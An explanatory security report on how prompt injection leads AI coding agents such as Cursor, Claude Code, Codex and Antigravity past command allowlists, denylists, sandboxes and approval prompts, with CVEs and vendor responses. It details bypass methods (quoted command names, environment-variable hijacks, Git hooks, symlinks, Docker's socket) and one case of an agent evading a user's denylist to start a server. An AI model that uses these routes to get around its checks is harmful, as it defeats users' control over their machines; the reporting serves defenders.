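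Cursor could further separate the two decisions by letting the agent work in a new folder while holding back automatic tasks, MCP servers and setup commands until the user had seen and approved them. The agent might still read an injected instruction in that folder, so it would need its usual restrictions, but a stranger's settings file could no longer start a program unnoticed. In version 3.1.17, Cursor's editor already required the user to approve setup commands for worktrees before they ran, according to a forum bug report from a user who wanted them to run automatically again.

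## Command allowlists that could be bypassed

Even in a trustworthy project, an agent may read an instruction that an attacker planted on a web page and propose the attacker's command. In auto-run mode, an allowlist often determines whether that command needs the user's approval. Since July 2025, researchers have published ways to bypass these lists in Cursor and many of its competitors. All the attacks below were demonstrations by researchers.

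### Two readings of the same line

The model proposes a command such as `git status && npm test`, which lists changed files and then runs the project's tests. The editor splits the line at `&&` and compares each part with the allowlist. It runs the line without asking the user only if both parts match. Anthropic documents this procedure for Claude Code, which recognises seven ways of joining commands. Claude Code also ignores certain prefixes, so approval for a test command still applies if the agent adds a time limit.

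The editor then passes the line to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell parses it under its own, much more complex rules. It removes quotation marks, fills in variables, and sometimes runs one command to insert its output into another. If the editor and the shell interpret the line differently, the editor may approve a harmless command while the shell runs something else. Cursor's check on protected file names failed for a similar reason.

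Even reading a command correctly may not be enough, because the same program can do very different things. Some file-search programs can delete the files they find or start another program for each one. A program's behavior can also depend on environment variables, named values that the shell passes to every program it starts. One of these sets which program Git uses to display long output. If an attacker has changed it, a command that normally lists a project's branches can start the attacker's program, even though the command's text is exactly what the user approved.

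### The denylist that Cursor gave up

Cursor once also offered a denylist, which let the agent run any command except those a user had banned. Backslash Security's *The Denylist Delusion* (2025) described four ways around it. An agent could encode a banned command, run it inside a second shell, save it in a script and run the script, or put quotation marks inside the command's name. In the last case, the shell removes the quotation marks and runs the command as usual, but the text no longer matches the denylist. Since an agent can always add more quotation marks, no list can include every spelling of a banned command.

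Cursor first replied that users should also have banned the shells and the command that makes a script executable. Those bans would have hindered the first three methods but not the fourth. Cursor later told Backslash Security that it would retire the denylist in version 1.3, and Backslash then reported that the feature was gone.

The denylist could also fail without an attacker. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user reported banning `npm` because the agent kept starting a development server. The agent still started it by setting a variable before the command on the same line. The result was only an annoyance, but an agent trying to finish a task can evidently use an unlisted form of a command by accident.

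Backslash recommended using the allowlist instead, which is sound in principle because an unfamiliar command triggers a prompt rather than running automatically, as it would under a denylist. But the editor can prompt only for commands it detects. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025), version 1.3 also fixed a flaw in Cursor's allowlist that let a command nested inside another run without approval. The flaw affected only people who had switched to an allowlist, because Cursor at the time required approval for every terminal command by default.

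HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) showed that, even after the earlier repair, a shorthand in common shells could hide a nested command from the allowlist check. Cursor fixed this in version 2.0.

The same version fixed CVE-2026-31854. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-31854* (2026), instructions on a website could lead the agent to run commands automatically if the attacker could also bypass the allowlist. The CVE description does not identify the bypass, which may be the one HiddenLayer found. The entry appeared on March 11, 2026, more than three months after HiddenLayer had named 2.0 as the first unaffected version, so anyone who relied on CVE entries to decide when to update would have learned of this flaw late. CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on the day the entry appeared, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-31854*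 (2026).

### Built-in commands that needed no approval

CVE-2026-22708 shows most clearly why matching command names is not enough. *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes two checks that Cursor applied to terminal commands. One was the user's allowlist, and the other, which ran on Cursor's servers, tested whether a command was really an executable program.

Most shell commands run separate programs, but the shell carries out some commands itself. These built-ins include `export`, which sets an environment variable for programs the shell starts afterwards. Cursor's server check treated built-ins as safe, so the agent could use them without approval even if the user's allowlist was empty.

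This allowed a two-step attack. An injected instruction first led the agent to change an environment variable without prompting the user. The agent then proposed a familiar command, such as listing Git branches, and the changed variable made that command start the attacker's program. The user saw no prompt for this second step if Git was on the allowlist, and otherwise had no obvious reason to refuse it.

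Lisichkin also found that some built-ins could write to a file or run another command without the second step. The official description, in NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, covers only the altered environment, not these one-step attacks.

Lisichkin argues that allowlists make the problem worse because they automatically approve the command that triggers the attack. This is true of the two-step version, but removing the allowlist would help only a little, because the user would see a prompt for an ordinary Git command and most people would approve it. The more serious error was letting the agent change the environment without asking.

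The underlying technique has been known since at least 2020, when the security company Elttam showed that environment variables could make common programming tools run other commands. As Lisichkin explains, an attacker at that time generally needed access to the victim's machine to set the variables. A coding agent removes that obstacle because it can set them itself after reading text an attacker wrote.

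Pillar Security, where Lisichkin works, reported the flaw on August 11, 2025. In September, Cursor called it a "systemic issue" and said it had two major projects under way. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3, and Lisichkin dates the fix to January 2026. Cursor now requires approval for any command that its server-side parser cannot classify. This corrects the main design error, which was to treat unrecognised commands as safe. But trusted commands still depend on environment variables, so any other way of changing one without approval could make the attack possible again.

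MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) includes CISA's assessment from the day of publication, which again lists no exploitation. The four flaws in Cursor's allowlist compare as follows:

| Flaw | What escaped the check | Fixed in | Made public | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54131 | A nested command | 1.3 | August 1, 2025 | 6.4 |
| CVE-2025-62354 | A nested command in shorthand | 2.0 | November 26, 2025 | 9.8 |
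| CVE-2026-22708 | Shell built-ins | 2.3 | January 14, 2026 | 7.2 or 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-31854 | Not specified | 2.0 | March 11, 2026 | 8.7 |

The first two flaws are similar, but their scores differ by more than three points. CVE-2026-22708 itself has two scores. GitHub gave it 7.2 under version 4.0 of the scale, treating the attack as complex and dependent on particular conditions. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22708* lists 9.8 under version 3.1, a score based on the attack being easy.

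### A search tool outside the strict mode

An agent can also start programs without proposing a terminal command. Google Antigravity's agent has a built-in tool for finding files by name, which passes the agent's search text to a separate search program. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) showed that Antigravity did not check this text, so the search program could treat it as an option, and one of the program's options starts another program.

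Antigravity has a Secure Mode that restricts network access, blocks writes outside the workspace and runs terminal commands in a sandbox. These restrictions did not stop the attack because Antigravity classed the search as a built-in tool and ran it before applying them. The demonstration worked with Secure Mode on and automatic execution off, the strictest configuration available.

Pillar reported the flaw on January 7, 2026, and Google marked it as fixed on February 28. Antigravity should have taken two familiar precautions, rejecting search text with unexpected characters and marking where the search program's options ended. Both are much easier than parsing a shell command, because a file search needs only a narrow range of inputs. The flaw is therefore a stronger argument against checking only terminal commands than against allowlists.

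OpenAI's Codex also kept a list of safe commands, but it trusted them by name without considering dangerous arguments or Git's possible side effects, according to Pillar Security's *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug.

### Deny rules that stopped at fifty commands

Claude Code still has a kind of denylist. Users can write deny rules that forbid certain commands, such as those that could send files to an outside server. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026) reported that Claude Code skipped these rules when a single line contained more than 50 commands. Claude Code instead showed a general prompt that said there were too many commands to check individually and asked whether to proceed.

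In an interactive session, the user therefore still had to approve the line, but the prompt did not show that the line contained a command the user had forbidden. Adversa adds that in automated runs, with no user present, Claude Code could approve such a line by itself.

Anthropic had introduced the limit because checking long lines froze the interface. Its engineers noted in the code that people do not write commands that long and that asking the user was a safe default. But a prompt injection in a hostile project file can lead the model to write a very long line that looks like a build process. Asking is a reasonable default for an unknown command, but it is weaker than a rule that blocks the command. The same code contained a newer parser that checked deny rules first, but the public version did not use it.

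Adversa's evidence suggests that the flaw arose because Anthropic put two checks in the wrong order. Adversa says that matching deny rules is a text comparison that takes little compute and needs no model, and recommends doing it before the 50-command limit applies. This explanation is simpler than Adversa's own, which presents the flaw as a sign that AI companies will cut security checks to save tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

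It is unclear which release fixed the flaw. Adversa wrote on April 4 that version 2.1.90 had "seemingly fixed" it, and cited a phrase from the release notes. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90* reproduces those notes and lists the phrase under checks for PowerShell, the Windows shell, but Adversa had described Bash rules. According to Anthropic's current documentation, though, a deny rule applies if any command in the line matches, including a nested one.

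Anthropic has widened its deny rules in other ways. According to its *Changelog*, version 2.1.113, released on April 17, 2026, extended them to commands that the agent starts through another program, such as `sudo`. Deny rules now also match commands that begin with a variable assignment, which would have caught the unwanted `npm` server in Cursor. Allow rules, by contrast, do not match such commands unless Claude Code treats the variable as safe. Even so, Anthropic warns that a deny rule "isn't a security boundary around the program", because an agent can start the same program in a form the rule doesn't cover.

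### Twenty-six findings in sixteen products

*Bad Vibes* (Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, 2026), an audit of coding agents presented at Black Hat Asia, included 26 command-injection findings in 16 products. In these cases, a prompt injection could get a command past the agent's approval check. Claude Code and Amazon's Kiro had four findings each, Cursor had three, and the other products had one or two each.

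Only seven of the 26 findings had CVEs, and five of those were reserved numbers without a public entry. The other two concerned Claude Code. Cursor's three findings and Kiro's four had none. A company that looked up its coding agents in a CVE database would have found almost nothing from this part of the audit. The counts support the researchers' view that a short list of CVEs is a poor guide to how many flaws a coding agent has. They can't be used to rank the products by safety, because they also depend on how much effort the researchers put into each one.

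In one case from the audit, Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, checked only the beginning of a line on Windows, so a forbidden command could follow an allowed one. Google then switched to PowerShell's own parser, a much better method, to find every command in the line. But PowerShell is a full programming language, and its code can start a program without using anything the parser classes as a command. Gemini CLI checked only the commands, so it still missed code that started programs this way.

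### What Cursor now promises

Cursor no longer presents the allowlist as protection against an attacker. In guidance that Lisichkin quoted in January 2026, Cursor called the list "best-effort" and said that "bypasses are possible". Its current description of the run modes is equally cautious. The caution is appropriate because the allowlist saves users from repetitive prompts but catches only some unwanted commands.

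Narrow entries make an allowlist safer. Anthropic recommends allowing a specific Git operation, such as viewing the history, because a rule that covers every Git command also covers options that make Git run another program. Even a narrow entry cannot protect against changes to the environment in which the command runs.

Lisichkin would abandon allowlists and run every command in isolation, and Cursor has moved partly in that direction by adding a sandbox. But Ashkenazi and Tsukerman point out that allowlisted commands usually run outside the sandbox. A developer who allowlists a command to avoid a prompt may therefore also remove the sandbox's limits on the damage that command can do.

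## Flaws in and around the agent's sandbox

An allowlist works only if the editor can predict what a command will do. With a sandbox, the editor doesn't have to, because the operating system blocks anything outside set limits. Between February and July 2026, researchers published ten flaws in or around the sandboxes of Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In some cases, the editor had set the limits wrongly. In others, the agent stayed within the limits but wrote a file that a program outside the sandbox later ran. All ten were researchers' demonstrations, with no known victims.

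### What Cursor's sandbox restricts

Cursor introduced its sandbox in version 2.0, at first only on Macs and for individual subscribers. According to the launch announcement, *Agent Sandboxing*, Cursor had noticed that users allowlisted whole shells, or file-search commands that looked harmless, and so gave the agent more power than they meant to. Cursor responded by letting commands run without approval inside the sandbox, rather than by making the allowlist more detailed. Sandboxed commands could read most files on the machine but write only to the workspace and a temporary folder, and they had no network access.

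Cursor tried several ways of sandboxing agents on macOS. Haugland (2026) explains in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, and programs that the agent had altered could then have inherited Cursor's trusted status. Containers would run only Linux programs, and virtual machines start too slowly and use too much memory. Cursor therefore chose Seatbelt, a macOS sandboxing tool that Apple deprecated in 2016 but Chrome still uses. On Linux, Cursor combines two kernel features, Landlock for files and seccomp for system calls. On Windows, it runs the Linux sandbox inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs, because Windows' own sandboxing features mostly suit browsers.

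Suppose the agent runs the login test from the earlier example. Cursor generates a policy from the project's settings, the employer's settings and `.cursorignore`, then starts the test under that policy. The test can write a log file in the project, but if it tries to change a file in the developer's home folder, the operating system returns an error. Early versions of the agent often retried the same command after such an error, so Cursor now tells the model which restriction caused the failure and sometimes suggests requesting more permissions. In Auto-review mode, the classifier reviews any attempt to rerun the command outside the sandbox.

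The workspace is not fully writable. The Mac policy that Haugland published in February 2026 blocked changes to `.vscode`, most of `.cursor`, workspace files, `.cursorignore`, and Git's hooks and main settings file. Without these restrictions, a sandboxed command could have repeated the settings-file attacks of 2025. The policy left Cursor's rules folder writable, and Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* still lists it as writable. An injected instruction could therefore cause the agent to save a rule there for later sessions. The sandbox would still limit the commands in those sessions, but it would not stop the model from reading the rule.

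When Haugland wrote, about a third of requests on supported systems ran with the sandbox, so most requests did not have its protection.

### DuneSlide

On February 19, 2026, the day after Cursor published Haugland's article, a research team at the security company Cato Networks reported two flaws that let an agent write outside the workspace. The team, Cato AI Labs, was formerly the research department of Aim Security, which had found CurXecute the year before. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes both flaws, which share its name.

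The first, CVE-2026-50548, concerned the working directory, the folder in which a terminal command runs. Cursor normally used the project's top folder, but the model could name another one in an optional field of the tool call. Cursor then let the command write to that folder without checking that it was inside the project. Commands could already write anywhere in the project, so this expanded their access only when the folder was outside it, and in that case Cursor should have refused or asked the user.

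An injected instruction could use this to attack the sandbox itself. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026) reports that an agent could overwrite the helper program that applies the sandbox, and later commands would then run without restrictions. The developer's account could change the helper file, so an attacker could take control of the helper once a sandboxed command could write to it.

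CVE-2026-50549 was an error in a different check. Before Cursor's file-writing tool changes a file, it resolves the path by following any symbolic links to the file's real location. If that location is in the workspace, the tool can write without approval. But when Cursor could not resolve a path, it checked the original path instead, so a symbolic link inside the workspace passed even if it pointed outside.

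MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) describes two ways to make the check fail: the target does not exist yet, or the agent has removed permission to read part of the path. The fallback may have been meant for new files, which have no location to resolve until they exist. It would be safer to resolve the folder that will contain the new file, and to refuse the write if that also fails.

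Cursor's documentation describes the sandbox as a layer for terminal commands, but the write in this second flaw went through the agent's own file tool, so calling it a sandbox failure is slightly misleading. The path check in Cursor's code was apparently the only barrier, so a mistake there was enough to allow the write. The effect on the user was the same as a sandbox failure, because the tool could also overwrite the sandbox helper.

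Ravia gives both flaws a score of 9.8, and the public entries give 9.3 under the newer version 4.0 of the scale. Both scores assume that the victim does nothing to help the attacker. Ravia calls the attacks "zero-click" for the same reason, although the developer must make a request that leads the agent to the attacker's text, for example in a web search result or a reply from an MCP server. CISA recorded no exploitation, but it made that assessment about fifteen minutes after the entries appeared, so it is very weak evidence about what happened afterwards.

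### The report that Cursor first rejected

Cursor rejected both reports on February 23. According to Ravia, it said that its threat model, the set of attacks the product should withstand, did not cover misuse of MCP servers, even ordinary ones such as the official connection to the task tracker Linear. Cato contacted Cursor's security team on February 26, and the team reopened the reports.

Version 3.0, released on April 2, fixed both flaws. Cursor had confirmed the working-directory fix the day before, but it did not confirm the symbolic-link fix until June 1. The public entries appeared on June 25, twelve weeks after the release.

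The first answer is hard to defend. The injected instruction could have come from a poisoned web page instead of an MCP server. More importantly, a sandbox should limit a command regardless of why the agent proposed it. Haugland's article introduces the risk mainly as a mistaken agent that deletes a database or leaks secrets, and the first reviewer may have thought about the sandbox the same way. But a mistaken agent can also choose the wrong working directory, so the reviewer could have accepted the report without deciding who was responsible for the server.

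### A Git hook left for later

Both DuneSlide flaws allowed a write that Cursor meant to prevent. CVE-2026-26268 did not require the agent to write outside the project.

Git keeps hooks, which are scripts it runs automatically, in a folder inside the project, along with the project's history and settings. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), Cursor did not properly protect these files before version 2.5. An agent that followed an injected instruction could write a hook from inside the sandbox. Without any further action by the agent, Git would run the hook outside the sandbox with the developer's rights the next time something triggered it, perhaps when the developer committed changes.

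Cursor disclosed the flaw on February 13, 2026. The security company Novee, which found it, published its own account on April 28, according to PolicyLayer's *Cursor Sandbox Escape via Git Hooks*. Git does not copy hooks when someone clones a project, but a project can contain a second repository, nested inside it as ordinary files, with its own hooks. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-8013* (2026) describes this route and says that the hooks run when the agent runs a routine Git command there. The developer therefore has to clone the project and then let the agent work in it, which is still an easy condition to meet. Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks* omits the second step, reporting that an attacker only needed to get a developer to clone a repository.

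Published scores for this flaw range from 8.0, in CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), to 9.9, from Positive Technologies. Both sources rate the possible harm the same, but CERT.hr rates the attack as complex and assumes the attacker already has high privileges, while Positive Technologies rates it as simple and assumes low privileges. Neither assumption about privileges fits well when the attacker is a stranger whose text the agent happens to read, because the privileges belong to the agent.

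### Settings written for a different agent

Coding agents also have hooks, which are unrelated to Git's but work in a similar way. A settings file names a command, and the agent's program runs it at a set point, such as the end of each turn. Anthropic's Claude Code keeps these settings in a project folder called `.claude`, and Cursor also accepted them so that a team's existing automation would work.

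Cohen (2026) showed in *The hook was already in the workspace* that Cursor ran commands from this file outside the sandbox and without a dedicated approval. The agent was allowed to write the file, and when its turn ended, Cursor's hook handler read the file and ran the command. In Cohen's demonstration, the command opened the calculator. The policy Haugland had published protected Cursor's own settings folder and the one inherited from VS Code, but it had no rule for `.claude`, a third settings folder that Cursor had started reading.

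INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) scores the flaw 8.5 and lists 3.0.0 as the fixed version. It adds that a malicious project could include the file, so an attacker would not need to trick the agent into writing it, and that the command could keep running after later turns.

Cohen proposed two fixes. Cursor could ask the user before running a hook from the workspace, and show the command and the file it came from. Or it could run hooks in the same sandbox as the agent's other commands, which Cohen considers the stronger fix. Cursor now also stops sandboxed commands from writing JSON files in `.claude`. That block would cover a file the agent wrote, but not one that came with a cloned repository, so Cursor still needs a check before the hook runs.

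### Seven findings from Pillar Security

Cohen's finding was one of seven that Pillar Security published on July 20, 2026, as *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*. For each finding, the table lists the component outside the agent's restrictions that made it possible.

| Product | Trusted component | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | macOS features that the sandbox left available | Google accepted the report as valid but downgraded it as hard to exploit |
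| Antigravity | The task runner inherited from VS Code | Google accepted the report as valid but downgraded it as hard to exploit |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Docker Desktop's background service | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI paid for the report but called it informational; the Gemini CLI team called it a documented risk |
| Codex | Git, which was on a list of safe commands | OpenAI fixed it in 0.95.0 and paid a bounty |
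| Cursor | The Python extension | Cursor fixed it in 3.1.2 (CVE-2026-73217) |
| Cursor | The Git integration | Cursor fixed it in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The hook engine | Cursor fixed it in 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |

Two summaries of these responses are too favourable. Pillar's overview lists the Docker problem as fixed, although its detailed article says that only Cursor fixed it. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* says that three vendors patched their products, but also that Google did not patch its two Antigravity flaws. Google's Gemini CLI team did not treat its case as a bug either. The four products come from only three companies, so the patches came from the other two, Cursor and OpenAI.

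The seven findings also vary more than the series title suggests. Four involve a file that the agent writes and another program later runs or acts on. The Codex flaw was a faulty allowlist, like those in the previous section. Mend.io's *WS-2026-0013* (2026) says that OpenAI fixed it by inspecting each Git command's arguments and settings, so that only truly read-only commands skip approval.

### Why blocking folder names did not help

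The trusted program can be an ordinary one, as in the Python finding. Python projects often have a virtual environment, a folder with its own Python program and libraries. When someone opens a project, Cursor's bundled Python extension looks for these environments and briefly runs the Python program in each one to learn its version. Lisichkin (2026), in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, found that a sandboxed agent could replace that program, and the extension would then run the replacement outside the sandbox.

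The agent had good reason to have write access there, because Python programmers often set up environments. Cursor could not have solved the problem by protecting the folder names that developers usually choose. The extension recognises an environment by the files in it, so an attacker could have used any name. Lisichkin confirmed this with folders whose names suggested stored data and finished builds.

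He recommended turning off the automatic search or stopping sandboxed commands from changing the files that make up an environment. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* lists the flaw as affecting Cursor for macOS before version 3.1.2.

Cursor's sandbox had a similar problem with Git. Git normally keeps a project's data in a folder called `.git`, but a project can store that data elsewhere and point to it. Cohen (2026), in *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, found that the sandbox protected only the usual location. Cursor's Git integration then read the unprotected settings and acted on them outside the sandbox. Cursor's checks on file names had already failed in a similar way in 2025. In the Python and Git cases, the programs acted on the files' contents or on a pointer to another location, so no list of file names could cover everything they would do.

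### Three answers about Docker

Docker Desktop runs programs in containers on a developer's computer. Its background service has wide access to the developer's files, and any program that can connect to the service can send it commands. In *One Docker socket to rule them all*, Lisichkin (2026) showed that a sandboxed agent with network access could use the service to change files it could not change directly. The sandbox restricted every process the agent started, but not Docker's service, which was running before the agent began.

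Lisichkin sent nearly the same report to all three vendors. Cursor rated the problem high severity and agreed that access to Docker belonged outside the sandbox. The attack stopped working in the next build.

OpenAI agreed that Codex should not behave this way but declined to request a CVE, saying that the attack depended on how the user had configured Codex. In the current permissions model, Codex refuses connections to local services such as Docker unless the user's settings explicitly allow them. The dependence on configuration is a reasonable argument for a lower severity score. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, had also found that Codex blocked outgoing network traffic by default, so an ordinary user would not have been exposed. A CVE would still have been useful, because a team that turned on network access to download libraries might not realise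 that it could also affect which files an agent can change.

The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already explained the risk. This is the weakest of the three answers. The warning may protect users who read it and know that Docker is running on the same machine, but no one else.

### Google's case for a lower severity

Google classed both of Pillar's Antigravity findings as valid security vulnerabilities. It lowered their severity because an attacker would have to deceive the user, or the user would have to trust a repository containing an indirect prompt injection. According to The Next Web, Google had not patched either flaw when the findings were published.

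Antigravity's Mac sandbox allows everything by default and blocks particular actions. To be safe, its policy has to name every dangerous feature of the operating system, including ones Apple adds later. If Google forgets one, a dangerous action stays possible and probably nobody notices. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI block everything by default and allow what the agent needs, so a forgotten entry makes some useful command fail and a user complains.

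In the other finding, the agent writes a task configuration that the editor later runs, even in Secure Mode. Google's reasoning has some merit here, since a trusted project may contain automatic tasks and a developer who trusts a hostile project is already in danger. But the developer decides whether to trust a project when opening the folder, and that decision also covers files the agent adds later. A developer can be right to trust a colleague's project and still be harmed if the agent later adds a task because of instructions on a web page, whose author the developer never trusted.

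### Repairing the boundary and repairing what lies beyond it

The DuneSlide flaws let the agent write outside the workspace, which it is not supposed to do. Cursor can enforce this limit in its own code by taking the writable area from the folder the user opened, ignoring any folder the model supplies, and refusing a write whenever it cannot establish where the file is. It can also run automated tests that try to write outside the workspace. Once the code is correct, it should stay correct whatever extensions the developer installs. Keeping the sandbox helper where the developer's account cannot change it would limit the damage from any remaining mistake.

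The user may not control all of the sandbox's settings. According to Cursor's reference, a project can include its own `sandbox.json`, which can add writable folders and permitted websites and generally takes priority over the user's own file. This is useful for teams that share a project, but it also lets whoever wrote a cloned repository propose wider access than the user would have chosen. Cursor's built-in protections and an employer's policy still apply, and a sandboxed agent cannot edit the project's file.

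None of these repairs would have stopped the attacks through Git hooks, `.claude` settings or Python environments, because the agent wrote only where it was allowed to. To stop those attacks, Cursor has to find the programs that act on the agent's files and change something about each one.

The most direct option is to stop the agent from writing the file. Zed's sandbox blocks all changes to the `.git` folder, and the agent may not request permission to make them, because a hook written there would run outside the sandbox. This rule is short and hard to get wrong, but recording a change in a project's history also writes to that folder, so the rule seems to leave that job to the developer. Cursor protects only particular files within the folder, which lets the agent do more, but Cursor has had to add to its list. The current list includes `.claude` and another Git settings file, neither of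 which was in the February policy.

Blocking the write isn't practical when the agent needs to create such files, as with Python environments. Pillar recommends running the other program under the same restrictions as the agent where possible. This would suit the Python extension's search, because a program that only reports its version needs hardly any permissions. It would be much harder for Docker, which is useful largely because of its wide access to the machine. The practical fix for Docker is to prevent the agent from connecting to it without approval.

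Pillar also wants editors to record whether the user, the repository or the agent created each file, so that they can ask the user before running something the agent wrote. This would address the weakness in folder trust that the Antigravity task exposed. Keeping the records accurate would take work, though, because developers and agents constantly edit the same files. Pillar sells a product that monitors these handovers, so it has an interest in presenting them as the central problem, but its suggested fixes would mostly be free for users if vendors adopted them.

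Cursor's successive fixes suggest how hard it is to close every path from a workspace file to a program outside the sandbox. Version 2.5 protected Git's hooks, 3.0 dealt with agent hooks and the alternative Git location, and 3.1.2 fixed the Python extension. Each fix closed one path, but an extension that a developer installs later may open another, and Cursor may not know about it.

### What the sandboxes still prevented

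The sandboxes Pillar tested gave some protection, so its conclusion that an agent that can write the future inputs of other systems "was never sandboxed in the first place" goes further than its own research supports. Lisichkin writes that Cursor's sandbox did a decent job of keeping the agent's writes away from the developer's home folder and SSH keys. The stricter policies in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI also blocked the route he had used to escape from Antigravity. The Docker attack worked against all three, but only if the agent had network access, because macOS treats a connection to Docker's service as network traffic.

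An injected command runs immediately with all the developer's rights if there is no sandbox. A sandbox forces the attacker to rely on a second program, and often to wait for it to run until the agent's turn ends or the developer next uses Git. This is sometimes a weak obstacle, since Cursor came with both the Python extension and the hook engine, and an attacker could expect to find them on most machines. But the flaws involving them were specific errors that Cursor could fix, whereas an attacker needs no such error when commands run unsandboxed.

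The sandboxes protect files from changes better than they protect secrets. By default, a sandboxed command can still read the folder that holds the developer's SSH keys, and it is mainly the limit on network access that stops the command from sending them elsewhere. Cursor blocks private network addresses and the address from which programs on a cloud server can obtain credentials. But sandboxed commands can reach GitHub and several large hosting services by default, and anyone can open an account on some of these sites. An attacker might be able to use such a site to receive stolen data. To close that gap, a developer can choose a network mode that permits only the sites in `sandbox.json`, or use the read mode that Cursor added in October 2026. In that mode, the only SSH file a sandboxed command can read is the list of servers the developer has connected to.

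## Approval prompts that did not show what would happen

When a sandbox blocks an action, or no sandbox covers it, the editor usually asks the user to approve it. In 2026, two security companies separately found that prompts in most well-known coding agents could name one file while the agent wrote to another. Other researchers found approvals that stayed valid after the approved command had changed, and prompts that did not show where a command came from. These were all demonstrations, with no known victims.

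### GhostApproval

Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on July 8, 2026, describes a flaw in Claude Code, Cursor, Antigravity, Windsurf and two editor extensions, Amazon Q Developer and Augment. The test project contained a symbolic link with an ordinary name, `project_settings.json`, that pointed to a sensitive file in the developer's home folder. When the developer asked for help setting up the project, the agent acted on instructions in the project and edited `project_settings.json`. The operating system followed the link, so the edit changed the sensitive file, which was outside the workspace.

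Wiz's main target was the file that lists the SSH keys accepted for logging in to the machine. Adding a key there helps an attacker only if the machine accepts SSH connections from outside, which many laptops don't. But in Augment, Wiz also changed the developer's shell startup file. Commands in that file run whenever the developer opens a terminal, so this attack needs no incoming connection.

Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity requested approval before writing, but their prompts showed only the link's name, not its target. Claude Code's prompt was "Make this edit to project_settings.json?", which gave even a careful developer no reason to refuse. The model's reasoning had identified the file as a link to sensitive settings, but the prompt did not include this, presumably because Claude Code builds the prompt from the path in the tool call. Ordinary code can check the link's target before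 displaying the prompt, so the fix does not depend on the model detecting the link.

Windsurf's agent also saved its edit to disk before showing the Accept and Reject buttons, so the attacker's key was already in place by the time the developer could press Reject. Amazon Q wrote first too, then offered an Undo button. Augment did not ask for approval to read or write files. In one test, it followed a link out of the project, read a file of fake cloud credentials and reported in the chat that it had found a key.

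ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports no evidence that anyone has used GhostApproval in a real attack.

### How the six vendors responded

Wiz reported the flaw to the vendors between February 12 and March 5, 2026. The table lists their responses and any known later changes.

| Product | When the agent wrote | Vendor's response | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
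| Amazon Q Developer | Before offering to undo | Amazon accepted the report | Amazon fixed it on May 27 (CVE-2026-12958) |
| Claude Code | After approval | Anthropic rejected the report | Newer versions follow the link and warn the user |
| Augment | Without asking | Augment acknowledged the report | No known fix |
| Cursor | After approval | Cursor accepted the report | Cursor fixed it in 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
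| Antigravity | After approval | Google accepted the report | Google fixed it on May 22 |
| Windsurf | Before asking | Cognition acknowledged the report after sixteen weeks | No known fix, but Cognition has since retired the old agent |

Google owns Wiz, so Wiz's praise for Google's cooperation isn't entirely independent, although it also praises Amazon's.

Cursor's CVE covers the path-checking error that Cato Networks reported eight days before Wiz did. Wiz dates the fix to June 5, but version 3.0 had been available since April 2.

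Amazon's repair may be incomplete. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a missing check on symbolic links, but does not mention the agent writing before it asked, or whether Amazon Q now waits for an answer. The missing check was the more dangerous error, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) scores it 8.5 under version 4.0 of the scale and 7.8 under version 3. The fix installs automatically unless a company's network blocks it.

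Windsurf's status is harder to establish because the product has changed. According to Digital Applied's *Windsurf Is Now Devin Desktop* (2026), Cognition renamed the editor on June 2 and set July 1 as the end date for Cascade, its original agent. Wiz had reported the flaw in March, so Wiz must have tested the older product. It is unclear whether the agents that replaced Cascade also write before the user approves.

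### Anthropic's case for rejecting the report

Anthropic replied to Wiz within a day, calling the scenario "outside our current threat model". It argued that the user has to confirm that they trust the folder before Claude Code starts a session there, and then has to approve the particular edit. In Anthropic's view, a user who approves an edit inside a folder that contains a malicious link has made a mistake that the product does not promise to prevent.

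This position has some merit. Harmless projects also contain symbolic links, and an ordinary text editor will follow a link and save to the file it points to. If a vendor accepted responsibility for everything a trusted folder might contain, that responsibility would be hard to limit.

Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information, and that approval of a misnamed file is "formally present but substantively empty". It left open who should recognise a deceptive project, but pointed out that Google, Amazon and Cursor had all treated the flaw as a vulnerability. Three out of six vendors is weak support. The argument about information is much stronger, because neither decision Anthropic cites was about the file that changed. The user trusted a folder, but the link led outside it. The user then approved an edit to a file in that folder, and the agent edited a different one.

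Amazon, by contrast, issued a CVE and a fix even for a flaw that worked only if the user had already trusted the workspace. This was the other flaw in its bulletin, CVE-2026-12957, which let commands in a project's configuration run automatically.

Wiz later found that Claude Code 2.1.173 and newer versions follow the link and warn the user before writing to a sensitive file. Wiz had assumed the warning might be a response to its report, but on July 7 Anthropic told Wiz that it had released the warning in version 2.1.32 on February 5, nine days before the report, after an internal review. If so, Anthropic had already decided to show users the hidden target when it ruled the problem out of scope.

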